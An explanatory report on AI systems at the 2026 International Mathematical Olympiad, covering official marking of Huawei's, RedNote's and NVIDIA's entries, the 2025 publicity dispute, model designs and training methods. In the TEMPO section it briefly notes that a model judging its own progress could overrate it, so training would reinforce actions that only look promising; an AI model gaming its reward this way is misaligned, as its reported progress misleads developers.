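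### Whether both scores of 42 were official

Both scores came from official marking, although the evidence is of a different kind for each company.

Huawei's score was confirmed in a congratulation from Gregor Dolinar, printed by 中华网. Dolinar is president of the IMO Board, the contest's international governing body, so the Chinese company's confirmation came from the international side rather than from the local hosts. The hosts were the Chinese Mathematical Society and Shanghai's education commission, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026).

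In this sentence, Dolinar does not say who did the marking. But the wording is very close to Dolinar's 2025 confirmation of Google DeepMind's 35 points, which added that "IMO graders" had found most of the solutions easy to follow. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces that earlier confirmation. The new quotation was made public through Huawei's promotional announcement, but a made-up congratulation from the IMO's president, published the day after the closing ceremony, would have been very easy to expose.

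For RedNote, the evidence is the company's statement to AFP, which explicitly mentions the official marking. Chinese technology media repeated this in stronger terms. QbitAI, in an article that 中华网 carried, called the result an official gold certification, the second in the world after Google's Gemini. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) describes the result in its headline as AI's first official gold with full marks. 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026) calls the model the first AI to receive full marks in the official marking. These articles probably rely on what RedNote told the press, so they add little to the company's statement.

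| Official entry | Score | Evidence of official marking | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia agent | 42 | Congratulation from the IMO's president, printed by 中华网 | Symbolic computation and geometry software |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Company statement to AFP | Python programs |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Paper by Moshkov and colleagues | None |

### What an official mark certifies

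For the certification, IMO graders read the written proofs that each company submitted and decided how many points each was worth. They did not inspect the AI systems. A score of 42 means that they judged all six proofs complete.

The low marks for NVIDIA's proofs on Problems 3 and 6 suggest that the graders applied this demanding standard strictly to AI entries.

In 2025, IMO president Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results, including the amount of computation, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quoted the statement in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. SpaceDaily reported the same caution about computing power and human involvement, and quoted the IMO as saying that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI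 models on this year's problems".

Computing power is the easiest of these for a company to quantify, if it chooses to. NVIDIA reported that its competition run took about 4,800 hours of processor time on its GB200 chips, equivalent to about 530 processors running throughout the two 4.5-hour sessions. Nobody could tell from another company's proofs if it had used a hundred times as many. OpenAI's Noam Brown declined to say how much computation the company's 2025 result took, calling it only "very expensive", according to a Reuters report in GDN Online.

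The marks also don't show how many attempts a system made. NVIDIA's system wrote 384 proofs of each problem in its first round alone, and the graders saw one. Riehl compares this to letting several students work separately and then hand in only the best of their solutions. The official rules evidently allowed it, since NVIDIA describes the method openly. But the mark applies only to the proof the system selected, so it can't be used to infer how often the model gets such a problem right.

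Tools differed between the entries too. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei's agent could use software for symbolic computation and for drawing geometric figures. Symbolic computation manipulates formulas exactly, as a student would by hand. On a geometry problem such as Problem 2, it could carry out the long algebra that comes from giving every point coordinates. RedNote's model could run Python, while NVIDIA's had to do everything in words. Equal scores therefore don't mean that the entries worked under the same conditions, although a proof has to be complete whatever tools helped to find it.

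钟 also describes Huawei's entry as an agent optimised for competitions rather than a general-purpose model. The graders marked only the proofs, so the official mark does not show whether a phone running Celia, the product that shares the agent's name, could produce them.

Human help was banned, but to confirm that a company had followed the rule, the organisers would need to watch its engineers or examine records of the run. A finished proof looks the same whether software or an engineer chose it from two drafts. Unless the organisers made such checks in 2026, the claim that no one helped rests on the companies' word, as it did when Dolinar gave the warning a year earlier.

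### The 2025 dispute

The IMO first coordinated officially with AI developers at the 2025 olympiad, held on Australia's Sunshine Coast. Companies had already been testing their systems on IMO problems independently for years. According to the Reuters report, IMO judges certified the results of the companies that cooperated, including Google, and the organisers asked these companies to publish their results on 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony.

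OpenAI had not officially entered. It gave the problems to an experimental model, had three former IMO medallists mark the proofs, and announced a gold-level score on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the model had worked under the students' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI ran the test and reported these conditions itself, and its markers did not have the confidential marking scheme.

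The blogger sragavan99 (2025), an Australian who had volunteered to help set and grade the problems, wrote in *IMO 2025* that an AI company made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner for the contestants straight after the ceremony, employees of another AI company went up to graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The blogger did not name the second company but blamed the rush on the first company's announcement, which had put its competitors under pressure to publish.

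Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also criticised the timing. He wrote on the Monday that his company had respected the IMO Board's original request that all AI laboratories wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI replied that a member of the IMO Board had given it permission to publish after the closing ceremony. Dolinar told Reuters that the IMO let the cooperating companies publish that Monday, a week earlier than planned.

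These accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. The request to wait until 28 July went to companies working with the IMO, and OpenAI was not one of them. OpenAI could have had one board member's permission while the board as a whole wanted everyone to wait. That answers the charge that it broke a rule, but it does little for the students, whose results were the only ones in the news for less than an hour. sragavan99 complained that coverage of the olympiad then focused on the AI scores.

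A more serious question was who had marked what. sragavan99 called claims that AI solutions had been "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, because asking a couple of individual graders for their opinion is very different from going through the channels that the leaders of the marking had endorsed. This seems to conflict with Dolinar's public confirmation of Google DeepMind's 35 points, but both may be right. Dolinar, as president of the IMO, could confirm a score even if not every AI proof had gone through the full marking process used for students' scripts.

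If a proof is complete and follows a familiar route, two competent graders working informally will probably give it the same 7 points as a full panel would. If it contains a small gap or an unusual argument, they need the marking scheme and need to know what their colleagues have decided about similar scripts. OpenAI and Google both published their 2025 proofs, which let other mathematicians look for such gaps. Such checking is particularly important for a claim of full marks, since losing a single point on any of the six problems would reduce the score from 42 to 41.

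### The critics' demands and the 2026 rules

In July 2025, a committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming equivalent of the IMO, learned that some AI companies had been invited to compete on site. The invitations came out of sponsorship talks, without the committee's involvement. The IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025) records that one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, and lists a lack of transparency among the main concerns.

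sragavan99 had a specific remedy in mind. AI tests on olympiad problems should take place in a controlled setting, under conditions that an arbiter outside the companies lays down and makes public. The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point, which Riehl reports: what an AI system can do on such problems depends on how one tests it. A score without its conditions is therefore only half a result.

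The 2026 procedure partly achieved this. RedNote and NVIDIA both describe a time limit, and the organisers marked both companies' proofs. Huawei and RedNote also waited at least a full day after the students' ceremony before announcing their results. These arrangements were plausibly a response to 2025. Each company still decided what to disclose about its computation, attempts and tools, and NVIDIA disclosed far more in its paper than Huawei or RedNote did in their announcements.

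The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI, 2026) published stricter rules for a separate AI track before its 2026 event. The model must submit its answers itself, using access details from the organisers. Within 30 minutes of the end of each day, it must also produce a short technical report on every problem, and the organisers publish all the reports afterwards. Only representatives who registered in advance may submit official results, and the AI models get their own ranking.

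Advance registration would make it harder for companies to hide poor scores, provided that the organisers publish the full ranking. Requiring the model to submit its own answers leaves less room for an engineer to intervene at the last moment. The technical reports are a weaker safeguard because they come from the system under test, and an outsider would still need the company's logs to check how many attempts the system made or processors it used.

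## Huawei's Celia

Celia is the assistant on Huawei phones that people use to get directions or set alarms. The agent that scored 42 was a separate system, and phone owners probably could not use it in July 2026. In a 30 July release about a physics contest, Huawei was still promising to bring this kind of technology to the Celia app gradually, according to 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026). 钟 reports that Huawei had also begun trying out parts of the agent in education and scientific computing.

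### The model behind the agent

Huawei did not name the agent's language model when it announced the score. An unsigned Daily News summary, *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, identifies the model as openPangu 2.0 Pro but gives no source.

The claim is plausible. Richard Yu (余承东), who chairs Huawei's device business, presented openPangu 2.0 at its launch on 12 June, about five weeks before the contest. Pro is the larger of the model's two main versions. IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026) reported that Huawei advertised the model as a good fit for agents on HarmonyOS, the operating system of its devices. Still, Huawei may have trained a special version on olympiad problems or combined several models, so the model described below is the agent's most likely base but not a confirmed one.

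openPangu 2.0 Pro is a mixture of experts with 505 billion parameters. It activates 18 billion of them, or just under 4%, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The "experts" are blocks of parameters inside the model, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

On 31 July, eleven days after the olympiad closed, Huawei published the model's weights, a technical report and basic code for running the model. According to the summary of the report in 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026), Huawei trained the model on about 34 trillion tokens in three stages. The first 25 trillion gave it general knowledge, the next 8 trillion concentrated on reasoning and programming, and the last 1.4 trillion included many long documents and records of agents at work.

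Huawei then fine-tuned the model on example answers and made specialist copies of it for logical reasoning, general questions, work as an agent, and programming. Each copy went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Training the copies separately kept progress in one field from undoing progress in another. Finally, Huawei merged the specialists' skills into one model by distillation, in which the combined model writes its own answers and learns to match what the relevant specialist would have written.

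Huawei released the code for the reinforcement learning on 28 September, and *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (李, 2026) lists mathematical reasoning among the code's typical uses. One method it supports is group relative policy optimisation, in which the model answers the same question several times and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the reasoning in the two correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because every score equals the average.

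This works easily when the answer is a number that software can check. Grading an olympiad proof requires a judge that can follow the argument, and 李 does not describe how Huawei rewarded proofs, if it trained on them at all. In the typical mathematical use that 李 lists, the model answers in a single turn, whereas the contest agent could use tools and revise its work. The public code therefore explains some of the model's mathematical ability but not how the agent wrote six complete proofs.

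The technical report does not help much in ranking the model either. According to 智东西, Huawei compared the Pro version only with the smaller Flash version, not with other companies' models. Huawei did acknowledge a clear gap with the best models on complex, real-world software engineering.

### What the model costs to run

The model needs enough memory for all 505 billion parameters, because the router may select any expert at any moment. The 18 billion active parameters determine most of the computation per token.

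At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Storing each parameter less precisely saves memory at some cost in quality. A developer called mrexodia converted the 92-billion-parameter Flash model to several levels of precision and published the file sizes in *openPangu 2.0 Flash GGUF*. Scaling them up gives an estimate for Pro:

| Precision | Flash, actual size | Pro, estimated size | 64 GB chips needed just to hold Pro |
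|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 183 GB | about 1,000 GB | 16 |
| 8 bits | 91 GB | about 500 GB | 8 |
| About 4 bits | 52 GB | about 285 GB | 5 |

The model needs more chips than this because it also has to store its intermediate results. For an earlier model with 718 billion parameters, Huawei specified at least 32 cards of 64 GB each, according to 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), although the parameters alone would have fitted on 23. By the same ratio, openPangu 2.0 Pro would need about 23 cards at 16 bits. No phone could hold it, so an assistant that used this model would have to send its questions to a data centre.

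openPangu 2.0 Pro needs little computation for the amount of memory it takes up. For each token, a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. That comes to about 36 billion operations for openPangu 2.0 Pro, compared with about a trillion if it used all its parameters. The older 718-billion-parameter model activates 39 billion parameters, so the new one does less than half as much computation per token.

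This design suits an olympiad agent because hundreds of attempts at a proof can share one copy of the parameters. Serving a single user's conversation would take the same terabyte of memory.

A standard language model processes all the earlier text when it generates a token, so each token takes more computation as the text grows. In openPangu 2.0 Pro, two of every three layers process only nearby text, while the third searches the whole text but retrieves only selected parts. In the Flash version, according to mrexodia, the layers that search the whole text retrieve 2,048 earlier tokens, about 2% of a 100,000-token text. A proof may depend on a lemma from much earlier in the reasoning, so the model's accuracy depends partly on whether the search finds the right lines. The model can handle up to 512,000 tokens at once, and it predicts three extra tokens at each step to generate text faster.

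Huawei's own measurements give an idea of how many attempts its model could have made. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model's fastest setting produces a token every 9.55 milliseconds, according to 智东西. At a slower setting of 20 milliseconds per token, which serves more requests at once, each chip produces 1,326 tokens per second, or about 21 million over a 4.5-hour session, the limit NVIDIA worked under. If one attempt at a problem took 100,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, each chip could make more than 200 attempts per session. At that rate, Huawei, which makes its own chips, could easily have made hundreds of attempts per problem.

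### The Ascend chips

Huawei developed those chips, called Ascend, while US export controls kept it from buying NVIDIA's best processors. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it used Ascend 910B chips for all three stages of the model's pretraining on 34 trillion tokens. The chips' supply chain may not be entirely Chinese. The article notes that earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained processor parts made by TSMC of Taiwan and memory made by Samsung of South Korea.

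The technical report also describes ways to use the CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of 384 chips joined by fast connections. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* identifies those chips as the newer Ascend 910C, so Huawei may have used different chips at different stages. Forrester considers the cluster a rival to NVIDIA's 72-processor GB200 NVL72 in computing performance. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using about five times as many, which makes the connections between them more important. During training, Huawei's software kept the heaviest traffic inside a cluster, where the connections are fastest.

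A model's shape also depends on the chips it is designed for. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paper on another language model for the Ascend 910C, found that a network with too many layers wastes the chip's capacity. The chip's matrix-multiplication units are very fast, but they sit idle during the other work that each extra layer adds, such as scheduling and moving data.

Huawei claimed at the launch that openPangu 2.0 could process up to twice as much text per chip as other leading open models. It focused on efficiency partly because it was short of computing power. Yu said the model had only 505 billion parameters because much of Huawei's computing power went to other Chinese companies and it had kept little for itself, according to IT之家.

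The olympiad agent very likely ran on Ascend chips, since Huawei built it, but none of this establishes that it did. Huawei's contest announcement does not mention hardware.

### How the agent solved the problems

Huawei's contest announcement lists the agent's abilities but not the steps it took. 钟 gives the fullest account, without citing a source. According to 钟, the agent first turned each problem from ordinary language into a formal representation. It then reasoned through many steps and went back to check intermediate results. Along the way, it could use software for symbolic computation and geometric drawing.

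"Formal representation" could mean that the agent translated the problems into Lean or a similar language, in which case a computer could have checked every step of its proofs. It could also mean that the agent only wrote the conditions as equations for its algebra software, which could check individual calculations but not the whole argument. The second reading seems more likely, because Huawei would have had strong reason to advertise six computer-checked proofs.

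The drawing software may have been most useful on Problem 2, where the proof in Evan Chen's notes depends on two midpoints that aren't in the problem statement. An agent that draws an accurate figure can measure where the circle through A, K and L crosses the sides, guess that one of these points is the midpoint of BY, and test the guess on a hundred other triangles. It would still have to prove the guess.

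千龙网 carries a similar description of the system that Huawei entered in the physics contest. That system checked each step of a derivation and went back to correct the error when it found a contradiction. It also left the exact algebra to symbolic software, since language models often make mistakes in long calculations. The overlap suggests that Huawei used much the same agent in both contests, though the company did not say so.

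Huawei has not disclosed whether its agent used a separate verifier. This matters because a model that reviews its own steps can repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error.

Its contest announcement also leaves out:

- the number of attempts at each problem, and how the agent chose the proof to submit;
- the time each proof took, and the number of chips;
- whether the agent had internet access;
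- the six proofs themselves.

The later releases do not fill these gaps. The weights of openPangu 2.0 Pro let outsiders test the model, but Huawei's July release did not include the contest harness. A successor, openPangu-2.1-Pro, went live on Huawei's cloud service on 15 November. 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) lists improvements in agents, programming and running speed but does not mention olympiad mathematics.

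### The physics olympiad

That summer, Huawei also entered Celia in the 56th International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), which drew more than 400 students from over 90 countries. Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper, according to 千龙网.

Of the paper's three long problems, one covered both the balance of forces in fluids and the scattering of particles near the speed of light, another covered repeated reflections of light, and another covered cooling by magnetism. Several came with diagrams, so the system had to extract angles, distances and physical conditions from them before calculating. The mathematical olympiad tests this skill much less, since even its geometry problems state every condition in words.

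Huawei said that Celia worked on the same theory problems as the students and that its answers were subject to the official marking standards. This could mean that official graders marked the answers or that someone else applied the official scheme. The IPhO's secretariat praised Celia's "gold-medal performance" as "a historic milestone" in a statement from its co-presidents and secretary-general. The organisers evidently accepted the result, but their statement does not give the score or mention graders. The IMO's president, by contrast, confirmed the 42 points in mathematics himself.

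The "gold-medal" label is based only on theory. The IPhO awards medals on the combined score from a theory paper and a laboratory exam, and Celia did not take the laboratory exam. Huawei compared Celia's score with a gold line for theory, without giving the figure.

The secretariat called this the first time that generative AI had successfully taken part in the theory contest. This refers to official participation, since AI systems had already done very well on such papers elsewhere. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simple agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, that got full marks on the previous year's paper. Those problems had been public for about seven months by then, so they could have been in the model's training data. Celia scored lower, at 28.6, but on a new paper, which is a better test of reasoning.

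Huawei did not report where Celia lost the other 1.4 points. Huawei says in the release that symbolic computation keeps results free of error. A breakdown of the marks would help test that claim by showing whether Celia made an algebra error, misread a diagram or got the physics wrong.

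## RedNote's dots-note-3.0

RedNote has disclosed more about its entry than Huawei has. It described how the system wrote and corrected its proofs, put the proof of Problem 3 online, and released a closely related model about four weeks after the exam. Some coverage wrongly treated the released model as the one that had scored 42.

### The company and its laboratory

Xiaohongshu is based in Shanghai, and its users share photos, videos, text posts and live streams. It drew attention abroad in early 2025, when some Americans joined because TikTok might be banned. It has invested in language models since 2023, according to Business Day's *China’s Rednote releases open-source AI model* (2025). However, ITBear's *小红书大模型dots-note-3.0 IMO满分摘金* (2026) notes that outsiders knew its technology mainly for recommending posts.

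RedNote formed its AI laboratory, Dots Studio, from its existing language-model team in early 2025. The laboratory's stated mission is to "build frontier intelligence for everyday life". Its first open model, dots.llm1, came out in June 2025 with 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, according to The Decoder's *Rednote releases its first open-source LLM with a Mixture-of-Experts architecture*.

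Tau-J, a core contributor on RedNote's olympiad team, previously worked on reinforcement learning at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

### How the system wrote its proofs

According to DataNorth, Dots Studio said it had built an internal harness around a branch of the model dots3-note Preview. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. A branch is usually a copy of a model that developers train separately, so it keeps most of what the original learned but has different parameters.

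Richard Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the "note" in dots-note-3.0 refers to the lightest version in the dots3 family, which also has two larger versions, jazz and aria. Dots-note-3.0 was still in beta during the contest.

The system started from the original LaTeX of each problem and did not use Lean. 机器之心 describes three steps to a finished proof, with the English names Proof, Verify and Refine.

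In the Proof step, the model tries different ideas and writes several candidate proofs. In the Verify step, it checks whether a proof is correct and complete, looking for forgotten conditions, gaps in the logic and loose derivations, and suggests improvements. In the Refine step, it rewrites the faulty parts and combines the results of several rounds into one proof to submit. A rewritten proof can go back to Verify, and the cycle can repeat.

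Problem 5, which asks for all functions that satisfy two inequalities, shows what one cycle could achieve. Suppose a draft proves that f shifts every number it moves by the same distance D, and concludes that f(x) = x + D everywhere. The Verify step should detect that f might leave some numbers unchanged. The Refine step then has to add a proof that f cannot move some numbers and leave others unchanged, and the next Verify step has to check that proof.

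Combining several drafts can help when a problem has separate parts. A full solution to Problem 3, for example, needs a good strategy for Liu Bang and another for Xiang Yu, and these might appear in different drafts. A system that could only pick its best draft would need to find both strategies in the same draft.

The model could also write and run Python programs. On Problem 6, a short program can list the first few hundred terms of the sequence and show how the pattern repeats. A program can also search for counterexamples to a claim in a draft, and the model can drop the claim if it finds one. But a claim that holds in a million cases may still be false, so the model has to check the reasoning as well.

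Repeated checking makes an accepted proof more likely to be correct. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. It then accepts 9 correct proofs and 9 flawed ones, so only half of the accepted proofs are correct. If these go through a second, independent check with the same error rates, about 8 correct proofs and 1 flawed one remain.

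The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. Dots Studio calls its method "recursive self-critique", which suggests that the same model wrote and checked the proofs. A model that checks its own proofs may miss the same error every time. Different instructions, fresh attempts and Python tests can reduce this risk but don't remove it.

机器之心 and DataNorth do not report how many drafts the system wrote, how many cycles it ran, how much computation it used or how it decided that a proof was ready. NVIDIA published these details for a similar search.

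Dots Studio considers self-critique a precondition for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to make itself or its successors better. It argues that a model has to find what is wrong with an answer before it can improve the answer. That is plausible, but the olympiad system improved only its proofs. The cycle as described does not change the model's parameters, so the model would start the next problem with the same abilities.

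### The proof of Problem 3

The Chinese coverage focused most on the system's solution to Problem 3, in which Liu and Xiang divide a stick. Wang Qiantong (汪千桐), a gold medallist at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, said that human contestants usually turn the game into a question about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines, and then use the way the dots are connected. Evan Chen's general proof does this, with one dot for each segment of the stick.

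RedNote's system used induction, which means proving one case and then showing that each case leads to the next. According to 机器之心, the system started with segments that shrink by a constant factor, then proved by induction that the length Liu loses stays below the same limit wherever Xiang cuts. For segments of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ, that limit has to be 2ⁿ − 1.

The difficulty in such a proof is choosing the right statement to prove. Evan Chen warns that the obvious one, that this division guarantees Liu at least 2ⁿ, is too weak for an induction on n. If Xiang cuts the longest segment, the players may take its parts in between pieces of the shorter segments, but the case n − 1 covers only the shorter segments. One has to prove something more general or use induction on something else, such as the number of turns.

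ITBear praises the system for choosing well what to induct on and which statement to prove by induction. It also quotes Liu Hanzuo (刘涵祚), a two-time gold medalist at the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, who called the proof correct and beautiful, with a compact structure. Wang said human contestants would find it hard to think of this approach.

Wang's comment probably makes the idea sound rarer than it is, since Evan Chen had already mentioned an induction for Liu's half of the problem in his notes of 17 July. Both medallists' comments also appeared in favourable coverage of RedNote's announcement. The proof may well be elegant, but the official graders' 7 points are better evidence that it is complete.

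### The model released in August

When RedNote announced its score, it promised to open-source dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", Richard Chen reported. On 14 August, Dots Studio released dots3-note Preview under the Apache 2.0 licence. It was the first public model in the dots3 family, but not the branch that had taken the test.

| | Contest system | dots3-note Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
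| Model | A branch of dots3-note Preview | The published version |
| Parameters | Not disclosed | 280 billion, of which 16 billion active |
| Harness | Internal, with Proof, Verify and Refine steps | Contest harness not included |
| Official IMO score | 42 | None |
| Weights | Not published | Open, under Apache 2.0 |

The coverage blurred this difference. A headline by 字母榜 suggested that the first AI with full marks at the IMO was now working out how to help people renovate homes and hold weddings, but the article attributes the score to a sibling of the released model. DataNorth corrects the claim that dots3-note scored 42.

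The score applies to the whole contest system, because that system produced the proofs the graders marked. Someone who downloads the preview and asks it for a proof is using different parameters, and gets a single attempt unless they build their own harness. While the contest branch and its harness remain private, nobody outside RedNote can test whether the preview would do better or worse than the branch in the same harness.

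Outsiders can still run the preview on the 2026 problems, but their results would be harder to interpret than the official result. Solutions had been public for four weeks when the preview came out, so some of them could have entered its training data.

The preview gives some idea of the kind of model that RedNote used. Its model card on Hugging Face, Dots Studio's *dots3-note-prev*, lists 46 layers, of which 45 contain experts. Each of those 45 has 256 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert is always active, so each token uses 9 of the 257 experts in a layer, or 3.5%. The active share of all the model's parameters is higher, at about 6%, because other parts of the model process every token.

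Like Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro, the preview can handle up to 512,000 tokens at once, and most of its layers process only nearby text. The other 13 layers search the whole text and retrieve 2,048 positions, about 0.4% of the maximum length.

Dots Studio recommends running the preview at 8 bits per parameter on a single server with eight graphics processors. At that precision, its 280 billion parameters take up about 280 gigabytes. A university department or a small company could run it, but an ordinary home computer has far too little memory.

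On 15 August, the day after the release, Huawei announced that it had adapted two of its Ascend hardware systems to run the preview, according to 每日经济新闻's *昇腾0Day适配小红书最新开源大模型dots3-note preview* (2026). The announcement concerns running the finished model and doesn't show which chips RedNote used to train it or to solve the olympiad problems.

In Dots Studio's own tests, the preview did well on abstract puzzles and less well on programming. It scored 81.39 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 72.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model works in a computer's command line, it scored 75.1, compared with 88.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. DataNorth notes that about half of the competitors' scores carry an asterisk that Dots Studio never explains. Neither benchmark requires written proofs, so these scores are weak evidence of how the preview would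 do at an olympiad.

Dots Studio promised to publish a full technical report on the model's design, training and evaluation within a week of the release. It missed that deadline, and the model card lists the report as "coming soon". By early December 2026, neither the report nor the contest model appeared to have been released. The laboratory was quicker to document its first open model, which *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (Huo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) described around the time of its release.

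### TEMPO: training for long tasks

RedNote mainly wants these models to help with everyday life. According to 机器之心, Dots Studio classifies tasks by how long they take and how easily someone can check the result. An olympiad problem is short and has clear marking rules. Planning a home renovation can take months, during which the customer's budget, taste and schedule may change.

The laboratory built VibeLifeBench, a benchmark of 200 such tasks. They cover ten areas, including travel, lawsuits and job hunting, and run in an environment with 22 simulated services. The median task spans 29 days and the longest about 111. Across the tasks, 7,453 scripted events change the situation, and more than 12,000 criteria measure how well the agent copes.

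Long tasks are also hard to train on. Dots Studio says a single attempt by an agent can take more than ten hours, and the model may receive a reward only at the end. If the attempt fails after hundreds of actions, the result doesn't show which action was the mistake.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Huawei's training code supports, is poorly suited to this. It compares the final scores of a group of attempts, so training has to wait until all of them are finished. In its basic form, it also gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a good decision in the second hour counts as bad if the agent ruins the task in the ninth.

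Dots Studio's alternative is TEMPO, short for Test-time-scaled Value Estimation with Macro-step Policy Optimization. As DataNorth explains, it divides a task into macro-steps, each consisting of several rounds of interaction with the environment. After each macro-step, the model stops acting and serves as its own critic, reasoning at length about the situation and estimating its total future reward. Training can then adjust the model before the task ends.

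Methods of this kind are called actor–critic methods. In their standard form, they judge a step by comparing the critic's estimates before and after it:

credit for a macro-step = reward earned during it + expected future reward after it − expected future reward before it.

Suppose a model is playing an unfamiliar game and gets 1 point for each level it completes. Before a macro-step, the critic predicts 2 more points. During the macro-step, the model completes no level but discovers what one of the buttons does, and the critic now predicts 3 more points. The credit is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, so training makes this kind of exploration more likely even though it hasn't earned any points yet. If the model instead completes a level but ends up in a position from which the critic predicts no more points, the credit is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1.

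DataNorth does not give TEMPO's exact formula, which may differ from this one. In TEMPO, the model itself makes the estimates, using test-time compute to reason before it outputs a number, whereas the critic in many actor–critic systems is a separate network that outputs a number directly. The reasoning should improve estimates in complicated situations, but it increases the compute needed for training. The model's estimates of its own progress could also be too high, in which case training would reinforce actions that only look promising.

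Dots Studio tested TEMPO on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games in which an agent must explore, learn and adapt. The winner of a summer 2025 competition on a preview version scored only 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Dots Studio reports that the model's average score after training with TEMPO was 31.5% higher than before that training and 20.6% higher than after training with GRPO.

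These two figures imply that GRPO improved on the starting checkpoint by only about 9%, since 1.315/1.206 is about 1.09. TEMPO's gain was therefore more than three times as large. But the percentages are relative, and the underlying scores may be low. The preview's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 6.9. If that was also the score after TEMPO training, which is only a guess, the starting checkpoint scored about 5.2 and the GRPO version about 5.7.

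A difference of one or two points could be partly luck, because training runs with the same method can end with different scores. A laboratory would rule this out by repeating the training several times and reporting how much the results vary. DataNorth found the two percentages only in a chart caption, with no table, number of runs or measure of variation. The gains are encouraging but don't yet establish that the method is reliably better than GRPO.

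Dots Studio has not said whether it used TEMPO to train the contest branch. It presented the method with the August release as a way to train agents for tasks that take tens of hours, much longer than an olympiad session. If it applied TEMPO before splitting off the contest branch, the branch would have inherited the effects, and practice at judging its own progress might have helped the model find gaps in its proofs. However, the Verify step doesn't depend on such training, since a harness can prompt any capable language model to criticise a proof.

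## An official entry published in full

NVIDIA's entry scored 30 out of 42, 12 points fewer than Huawei's and RedNote's, but it is the only one of the three that outsiders can examine from the training data to the submitted proofs. NVIDIA published its two contest models on 3 September 2026, according to *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL*, the Hugging Face page for one of them. It also released the training data, the code and the six graded proofs, and Moshkov and colleagues explain how these fit together.

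The paper gives one worked example, with numbers, of how an AI system earns official points at the olympiad. It does not describe Huawei's or RedNote's system. Both had tools that NVIDIA's system lacked, and neither company has published the size of its search.

The method is a generate–verify–refine cycle that repeats until a proof passes or time runs out. RedNote's Proof, Verify and Refine steps follow the same general cycle.

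### The search

NVIDIA's system runs three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. NVIDIA had already released one version, the general model, to the public. The other two, the SFT model and the RL model, specialize in proofs and are named after their training methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

In the first round, each of the three models answers eight prompts 16 times each, producing 384 drafts per problem. One prompt asks only for a complete proof and an honest evaluation of it. The other seven prescribe ways of working. One tells the model to find the smallest intermediate claims that would make the problem easy, and to prove those first. Another suggests looking for a quantity that stays the same or keeps falling, which is how the solutions to Problem 1 work. A third tells the model to look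 for flaws in its own argument by checking boundary cases and unintended extra solutions.

The prompts differ so that the drafts will differ too. If all 384 drafts came from one prompt, many of them would probably use the same idea and fail at the same step.

The SFT and RL models then each judge every draft eight times, without seeing a reference solution. Each judgment consists of a written critique and a score. A complete and correct proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe omission gets 0. The system accepts a proof only if it gets a 1 in all 16 judgments.

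This is a severe test. Suppose that each judgment has an 80% chance of missing the flaw in a bad proof and a 95% chance of approving a good one. If the judgments were independent, the bad proof would survive all 16 only about 3% of the time, but the good one would pass only 44% of the time. (Judgments from two closely related models are not fully independent, so some flaws get past all of them.)

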